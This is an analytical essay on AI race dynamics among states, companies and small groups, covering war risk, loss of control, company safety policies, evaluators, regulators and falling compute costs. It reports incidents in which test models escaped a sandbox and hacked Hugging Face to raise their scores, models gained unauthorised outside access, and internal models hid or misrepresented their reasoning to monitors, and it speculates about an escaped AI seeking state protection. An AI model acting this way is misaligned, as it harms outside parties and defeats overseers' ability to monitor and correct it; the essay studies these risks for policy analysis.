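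They think an attacker might choose a limited strike. It could use hacking, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, and gamble that the victim would not respond with all-out nuclear war. It would have to strike before the superintelligence was finished because, if the racing argument's assumptions hold, resistance would be hopeless afterwards.

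American statements give other countries some grounds for worry. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

There are good reasons to doubt such a war would happen. Rendall and colleagues point out that superintelligence is still theoretical and that leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to end the rival's programme. Above all, both leading countries have nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq had none to use in return when Israel bombed its nuclear reactor in 1981. Rendall and colleagues, citing Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless.

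Mueller adds that China might not want to stop American research. It could let the United States go first, steal the results and count on using them better. In that case, bombing American laboratories would destroy the research China hoped to copy. In July 2025 Mueller and three RAND colleagues published the article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

These arguments apply more strongly to open war than to covert attacks. Hacking, sabotage and the assassination of researchers can cost very little, and the victim may be unable to prove who did it, so the threat of retaliation is a weaker deterrent. An AI programme also has many weak points, and protecting all of them is expensive. A campaign of sabotage could grow into a larger conflict that neither side planned.

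The case against open war also gets weaker as AI improves. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Clear evidence that superintelligence was close might persuade leaders to take safety seriously, but it would also give them their best reason to attack.

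#### Taiwan

A war over AI is easiest to imagine in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its territory. The more important AI seems, the more each side would lose if the other controlled those chips.

Fearon's reassurance is weaker for Taiwan. He thinks nuclear weapons protect a country's vital interests much better than disputed territory, and he lists Taiwan among the issues over which nuclear powers might run a serious risk of war. If China were the first to have AI that was much better at picking targets, it could use that AI to disable American forces in the region at the start of an invasion.

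But a war might cut off the supply of chips to both sides. Fearon also thinks that fear of undetected enemy hacking would make commanders less confident in any complicated operation, and so slower to start one.

#### Automated decisions

A race would also push armed forces to let AI make faster decisions. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote another of the RAND papers, warns of a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Automated systems on each side could respond to each other so quickly that a war started before any leader understood what was happening.

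Rendall and colleagues worry that the same pressure could extend to nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. A weaker state that was falling further behind might want an AI version. But an AI could misread a crisis that people would understand. The strategist Kenneth Payne thinks that an AI programmed to assume that its opponents were rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

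Governments have started to address this danger. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But these agreements don't bind the seven other nuclear powers, and a human in charge offers little protection if he has only a few minutes to decide and relies on an AI's account of what is happening.

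#### Could a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, whose paper opens the RAND collection, thinks that dragging out the race could be worse than finishing it. In her view, the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals have and intend. From 1945 to 1962, similar uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten this period. AGI might also help leaders predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid misunderstandings.

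Kreps assumes that governments and companies can follow each other's progress through published tests, disclosures about models and the amount of compute in use. Companies that sell AI publish some of this, but a government that thought it was racing for a decisive advantage would have strong reasons to stop them from doing so. A race between states would then produce the speed she wants, but without the openness she relies on to make it safe.

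Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and governments will have less time to agree on how to share information.

### Loss of control

The racing model explains why a close race leads to fewer precautions, and Shulman and Armstrong describe how that might happen in practice. With more compute, an AI can think faster or run as many more copies, which speeds up research but leaves people unable to check the AI's work in detail. An AI that makes decisions at that speed also needs very general methods, which make its behaviour harder to predict. A laboratory could keep its AI slow enough to supervise, but it might not do so if it expected a rival to finish next month.

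Officials might knowingly accept a large risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who felt that way about a rival's superintelligence might tolerate a 10% or higher chance of losing control of their own.

The history of the atomic bomb provides little evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon because of a serious risk to the whole world. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their rough calculations suggested that this was extremely unlikely, so their leaders never had to make that choice.

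Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race also make it dangerous. A superintelligence that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could presumably also defeat those of the country that built it. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely quickly, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly has less reason to fear losing control, but also less reason to race.

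Rivalry could also help an AI that had already escaped. Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests that it might send its code to foreign governments that have little to lose, along with instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. The AI would be much harder to shut down if a government was protecting it.

A race would do much less harm if making AI safe turned out to be easy, but researchers disagree about how likely misaligned AI is. In a large 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

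Rivals also have a common interest, since no government wants another to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think that governments would have similar reasons to share ways of keeping AI under control. That seems plausible for a safety method that works like a separate lock, but less so for one that also makes the AI more capable, because sharing it would help the rival catch up.

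Fearon's argument about deterrence offers no reassurance about AI that acts on its own, a subject on which he writes that he has no considered view. Nuclear deterrence depends on people's fear of losing their cities, which an AI might not share.

### Power inside the winning state

Even if a state won the race, avoided a war and kept control of its AI, its citizens could still lose their freedom. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also give the people in charge of it unprecedented power at home. A race increases this danger because the government has to work quickly and in secret, which leaves the public little chance to object.

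Today even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Fearon cites a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to take over a country. They describe a workforce of AI systems that is loyal to one person and might also command robots and drones. A leader with such a workforce would have far less to fear from soldiers who refused to obey.

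One objection is that the United States built the atomic bomb in secret, had a monopoly on it for four years and remained a democracy. But an atomic bomb is almost useless for controlling a country's own population, and the president still needed the cooperation of thousands of people.

A better reply from supporters of racing is that a permanent dictatorship run from Beijing would be worse than a risk to American democracy. Rendall and colleagues accept that Aschenbrenner reasonably feared enduring totalitarian rule, but point out that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator. A government that moved slowly would at least have time to put courts and elected representatives in charge of the AI before it became too powerful to resist.

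To win in any worthwhile sense, a state would therefore have to avoid a war, keep control of its AI and preserve its own institutions. If it had an 80% chance of each, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 50% chance of achieving all three, and the possibility that its rival finished first would lower that further.

### Are the United States and China racing?

A state race is a competition between states to be first to AGI or superintelligence for the sake of power or security. Many governments want a strong AI industry, but that alone does not make a race. Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which did not require a race to superintelligence.

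Much of the evidence for a state race comes from the United States. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration called its July 2025 policy *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. *Please don't win the AI race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Trump as saying that America started the AI race and is going to win it. Rendall and colleagues quote a shorter version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which the *New York Times* reported in September 2026.

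American policy has been less consistent than these statements. The action plan endorses open-weight models, as Kreps notes, although China can download them. The government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips but has also tightened them, and it has let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In November 2026 analysts thought new American restrictions on AI chips could strain the fragile truce between the two countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

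American technology companies did a lot to promote the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, placed in the *Washington Post* just after Trump's inauguration in January 2025. In it, Wang told the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen used the threat from China to argue against AI safety regulation.

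These people had something to gain from the story, so it is worth looking for other evidence, though the story could still be true. Rendall and colleagues compare them to past groups that had inside information, had a stake in competitive policies, and exaggerated foreign threats.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not obviously seem to be trying to get there first, at least in public. They also see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies still publish many of their best models for anyone to download, which would be odd if they were racing to build a secret weapon.

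Americans are not the only ones who describe AI development as a competition. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (roughly, "From Technological Change to Global Governance"), writes that all the major countries see AI as a key field for seizing the commanding heights of future development, and that they are competing fiercely. But he mainly means competition over models, energy, industry and influence over global rules, not an attempt to disarm a rival.

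Some Chinese companies have bigger ambitions. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that repeatedly improves itself "a very plain idea". Chinese companies now seem to jacquesthibs to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

#### The talks of autumn 2026

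Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. In September, when Xi visited the United States, they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments had just held talks on AI while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public.

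Before the leaders met again, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026), roughly "How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance". Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing also warns that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that humans did not expect, and might even threaten human survival, and that no country could manage such risks alone. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, according to jacquesthibs.

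*Qiushi's* website had already covered the subject in July, when Zhong (2026) discussed an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The article, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), described growing agreement that loss of control was a real risk, and blamed the American preference for letting the market lead.

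The November essay shows that a senior Party journal is willing to print the idea that AI could be dangerous to everyone, which gives Chinese officials more room to say so. It does not show that China has decided to hold back. It may express only the journal's view, and it does not call for slowing down. It is also partly an argument against American policy, since Qing complains that certain countries use export controls and exclusive clubs to divide the world's AI industry, and that this makes agreement on military AI harder.

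Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Bessent described the understanding about military decisions. China's published record of the meeting adds little detail, jacquesthibs notes. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

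*Qiushi's* website published two articles on 27 November. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?") repeated the warning about human survival. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working Together to Build a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System") proposed starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Successes there might build trust, but they would do little to slow a race to superintelligence if one began soon.

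The evidence suggests that the two countries are competing hard over AI but are not yet in a full state race. A secret programme might exist, though it would be hard to hide at the scale that leading AI now requires. A race could begin quickly, because a government could start one just because it believes its rival has. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could push China into a real one. Signs of a real race would include a sudden end to the release of leading Chinese models, government control of the top laboratories in either country, and researchers who stop publishing their work.

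## Development by companies: market pressure and its limits

A company that loses the race to AGI may lose customers, investors and staff, but it doesn't risk invasion, as a state might. It also works under laws that its own government can enforce. Even so, companies take risks with safety because they get most of the reward for being early and bear only part of the harm from an accident.

### Why companies hurry

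Releasing a model early brings in revenue and attracts the investment that pays for the next model's compute. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale, in which the company set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the same week, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

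Some safety work delays release, and most of the harm it prevents would fall on people outside the company. Suppose, with invented figures, that two more months of testing would cost a company $2 billion in sales and cut the chance of a $500 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The testing would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, more than the lost sales, so it is worth doing. But if outsiders would bear nine-tenths of the harm, the testing would reduce the company's own expected losses by only $0.5 billion, and the company would make more money by skipping it.

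Liability law can narrow this gap by making a company pay for the damage it does to others. In the example, a company that expected to pay for all the damage would do the testing. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability is a weaker deterrent against accidents that would cause damage worth many times the company's assets. It is no deterrent against an accident that would leave nobody alive to bring a lawsuit.

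Competition can also favour safety. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. But recruits and customers can reward only the practices they can see. Amodei also concedes that a company influences others most when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

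### Changes to safety policies

The leading companies publish policies describing the safeguards they will have in place before they train or release models with dangerous abilities. Each company writes its own policy and can change it.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready, but dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

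Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists further changes. The company had updated its thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological or chemical weapons. It had also changed its rules on redacting and reviewing risk reports.

Revising a policy does not always weaken it, since developers learn more about their models and may find that an old threshold measures the wrong thing. Both companies also became more cautious in some ways during 2026. But each company decides when to change the rules it has to follow, and may do so just as one of its own models approaches a threshold.

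### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a research model that the company used only internally. According to its technical report, OpenAI ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and from its other systems. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities.

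Working as a group of agents, the models attacked OpenAI's own research systems and reached the open internet. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), they then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the test. They broke into its systems and took information that helped them score higher.

Nobody had asked the models to cheat. OpenAI wanted to measure how capable they were, but the models pursued a high score, and cheating was one way to get it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes the underlying problem. Companies improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. More capable models are better at finding ways to collect the reward without doing the task as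 intended.

There had been signs of trouble. OpenAI found that agents had begun communicating with each other in unexpected ways in May and had caused an outage in one of its internal services in early July. An employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening for a while. In September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began to hack outside systems.

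The attack on Hugging Face lasted a weekend and involved thousands of actions. Hugging Face reported it to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its part five days later. The employee told Booth that OpenAI carefully monitored agents doing internal work on its coding platform, but did not by default monitor models undergoing tests. OpenAI later concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe.

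OpenAI already had a tool that might have caught the problem but was not using it where the most dangerous model was running. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems of the kind used in nuclear plants, pointed out that such plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. OpenAI's sandbox was still connected to a service for downloading software. Better security of this kind was available in July and would have made an escape harder, though it would not solve misalignment.

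The immediate harm was limited, but Amodei worried about what would happen if more capable agents behaved in the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that in six to 12 months a group of such agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

#### What followed

No American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. California and New York make large AI companies report critical safety incidents, but only those that could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said that the version the legislature first passed would have covered this incident, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

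On 26 August OpenAI published its account alongside a separate investigation by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. OpenAI promised tighter security around its research, more monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work, changes to training, and a central incident-response team. That month it also said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

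Anthropic also searched about 141,000 records of tests and disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the company did not find until August. In all four, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected. The models had not broken out of their test environments, so these cases are weaker evidence of misalignment than OpenAI's. The January case is still good evidence that a leading company can miss an intrusion by its own model for seven months. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

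### The September call for a slowdown

In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly warned that AI threatened humanity. On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower development. Over the next nine hours, the heads of three other AI companies broadly agreed with him (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct although the details needed work.

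Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind were the Hugging Face incident and the drastically faster progress in AI since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI systems helping to build their successors. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak models of the time. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of alignment research before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, though he was not asking companies to stop training.

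He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. They would check that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
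3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei divided the third step by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Testing models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country its deterrent.

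Altman wanted federal safety standards. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called for a national law that would require tests of the most advanced models and let the government block unsafe ones. She also called for a ban on selling the best chips to China. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a forced pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal.

#### Competition law and China

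An agreement between rival companies to hold back their products can conflict with competition law, because it can look much like a cartel restricting supply to raise prices, even if the motive is safety. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Altman responded to the same worry by saying OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption before working on safety.

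Both are probably right. A company can slow itself down or let evaluators in without anyone's permission. A joint limit on speed is riskier, but it would also help most. In Gan's model, a common pace for all the laboratories lowered the chance of catastrophe far more than one laboratory's restraint did.

Competition with China also limits any slowdown. Amodei argued that if democratic countries slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them. That lead is about half a year, shorter than the extra year or two he wants. Export controls on chips might widen it, but otherwise his second step depends on at least part of his third.

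#### Were they sincere?

Some critics saw self-interest in the call for a slowdown. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for an end to open-source AI and for a concentration of power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their call was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to control.

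The critics have reason to question the companies' motives, because the call came when Congress was under pressure to act, and companies that help write moderate rules may avoid harsher ones. But OpenAI also made a sacrifice. Altman said it would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do, while Anthropic went ahead with its own sale. Sacks's test is still poor, because a company that refuses to slow down alone may believe that its restraint would achieve little while its rivals carried on.

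#### The White House's response

President Trump opposed the call, and his administration did not want the United States to lose its edge over China. On 29 September he brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House, where they signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Basu, the one-page document provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legal duties. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

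#### What had changed by December

The first step had gone furthest. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the accord recommended something similar for the other companies.

The second had produced no binding limit on speed. Amodei's November essay still offered an early outline of a law, which would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people involved) and pace the development of leading models more generally. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

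The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, but announced no limit on how fast either would develop AI.

### Outside evaluators

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best test so far of whether outsiders can hold a company to its commitments. Early in 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that claim.

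METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable. The reviewers also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

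The October reviewers had relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much wider access for its November work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on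 what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

METR could publish its main conclusions, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the most informative evidence to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable for a company and may even be right from a safety point of view, but it means that competition limits what the public can check.

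Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also makes an objection that is harder to answer, which is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR has been willing to embarrass Anthropic by publishing criticisms, but this is not evidence that it could stop a dangerous project.

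Even an independent auditor would have trouble knowing what to measure. Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for testing whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

### Regulators

Regulators can inspect companies and force them to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). No regulator has similar powers over a foreign government's AI programme.

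The Commission had not reached any findings by early December. In October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month, after they disclosed that agents had hacked outside systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission might have no power over the kind of activity that led to the July incident.

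Companies probably fear losing European customers more than they fear a fine, since 3% of one year's turnover is small next to a valuation of more than a trillion dollars. But the loss of customers is less of a threat when a company never intends to sell the model.

### Staff, and the models nobody outside can use

A company's employees often know about a danger before any regulator does. They can resign, as Coxon did, or talk to journalists, and a company that depends on a few sought-after researchers has reason to listen. People working on a secret government project might face prison for talking to journalists.

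On 24 November Mills reported, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and the sources said the internal models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some of the most advanced hid their reasoning, or wrote out a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others thought companies should stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

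OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot examine the models they describe, so it is hard to judge how widespread these fears are. But the fears fit the July incident and METR's doubts about Anthropic's safeguards, and they make it difficult to argue that companies race because they fail to see the danger. Amodei described the danger in public in September, and METR found his company's models improving at double the earlier rate in the autumn. This suggests that awareness of the danger is not enough to make a company slow down alone. It does not prove hypocrisy, because Amodei had asked for a slowdown that others would join and still thought that stopping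 was neither feasible nor desirable while authoritarian states might build AI first.

According to Mills, the companies were also debating whether to keep their future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse of the models, but it would do much less to prevent loss of control. Customers could no longer report bad behaviour, and the company could still use the models to build stronger ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the research model behind much of the July attack was internal.

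## Independent researchers and small groups

Independent researchers don't have to satisfy shareholders or fear a rival army, so they have less reason to hurry than a company or a state. Nobody checks their work either, but this has mattered little so far because building a leading model costs far more than a small group can afford.

### Why a small group is unlikely to be first

Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the cost of the most expensive training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars each, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. That excludes experiments, which use most of AI companies' research compute, according to Epoch AI. Figures collected by Epoch AI show that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). A group with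 $1 million would have about one ten-thousandth of what Anthropic spent that quarter.

The gap in chips and staff is just as wide. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, now the largest known data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees in mid-2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, though many do not do research. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, so $1 million would not cover three of their salaries for a year, even if none of it were spent on chips.

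A small group could still build AGI first if AGI depended more on one clever idea than on compute, but recent history is not encouraging. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern language models and reasoning models, and testing whether a new idea works at scale usually takes many chips. Small teams have done better at copying existing systems. A few academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

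Many small groups have tried to build AGI anyway. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* found 72 active projects in 37 countries. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) did the survey for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, by searching journals, conference proceedings, the web, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted a project as active if it had shown any public sign of activity since 2018, even a blog post.

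Of the 72 projects, private companies ran 39 and academic institutions ran 15. Seven had no institution behind them. Nonprofits and publicly traded companies ran six each, and governments ran three. (Four projects are counted in two categories.) The largest projects, which included DeepMind and OpenAI, had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. Most projects were doing nothing about safety, and some openly dismissed the subject.

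The survey was rough even in 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched mainly in English and left out deep-learning projects that did not explicitly aim at AGI, because there were too many to examine individually. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is the method behind today's leading models. Nobody seems to have repeated the count since, and anyone who did would have to decide whether a person modifying an open-weight model at home was running an AGI project. The 2020 figures suggest that small groups lacked money more than they lacked interest.

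### What is bringing the cost down

Better algorithms and training data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given ability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho guesses that this compute falls about tenfold a year. The evidence is poor, and his 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gives estimates from 16-fold to 60-fold a year for developers who are catching up.

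Chips are getting cheaper too. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, their performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that continues and the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, the cost of that ability falls by a factor of 10 × 1.49, or about 15, each year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $67 million after one year, $4.5 million after two and $300,000 after three. The cost would fall below $1 million after about two years and seven months.

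| Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly fall in cost, with cheaper chips | Time from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 15-fold | 2.6 years |
| 50-fold | 75-fold | 1.6 years |

Falling chip prices alone would take about 17 years to do this, so the answer depends mostly on the least certain number. The table also covers only the final training run. A group that did not already know the training method would have to pay for experiments as well.

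Small developers may benefit less than these rates suggest. Earlier research had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales, because some of the most important improvements help more as developers use more compute. But a group with $1 million could buy several hundred thousand times as much compute as their largest experiment used, assuming an H100 rents for about $2 an hour, and would probably get much more of the benefit.

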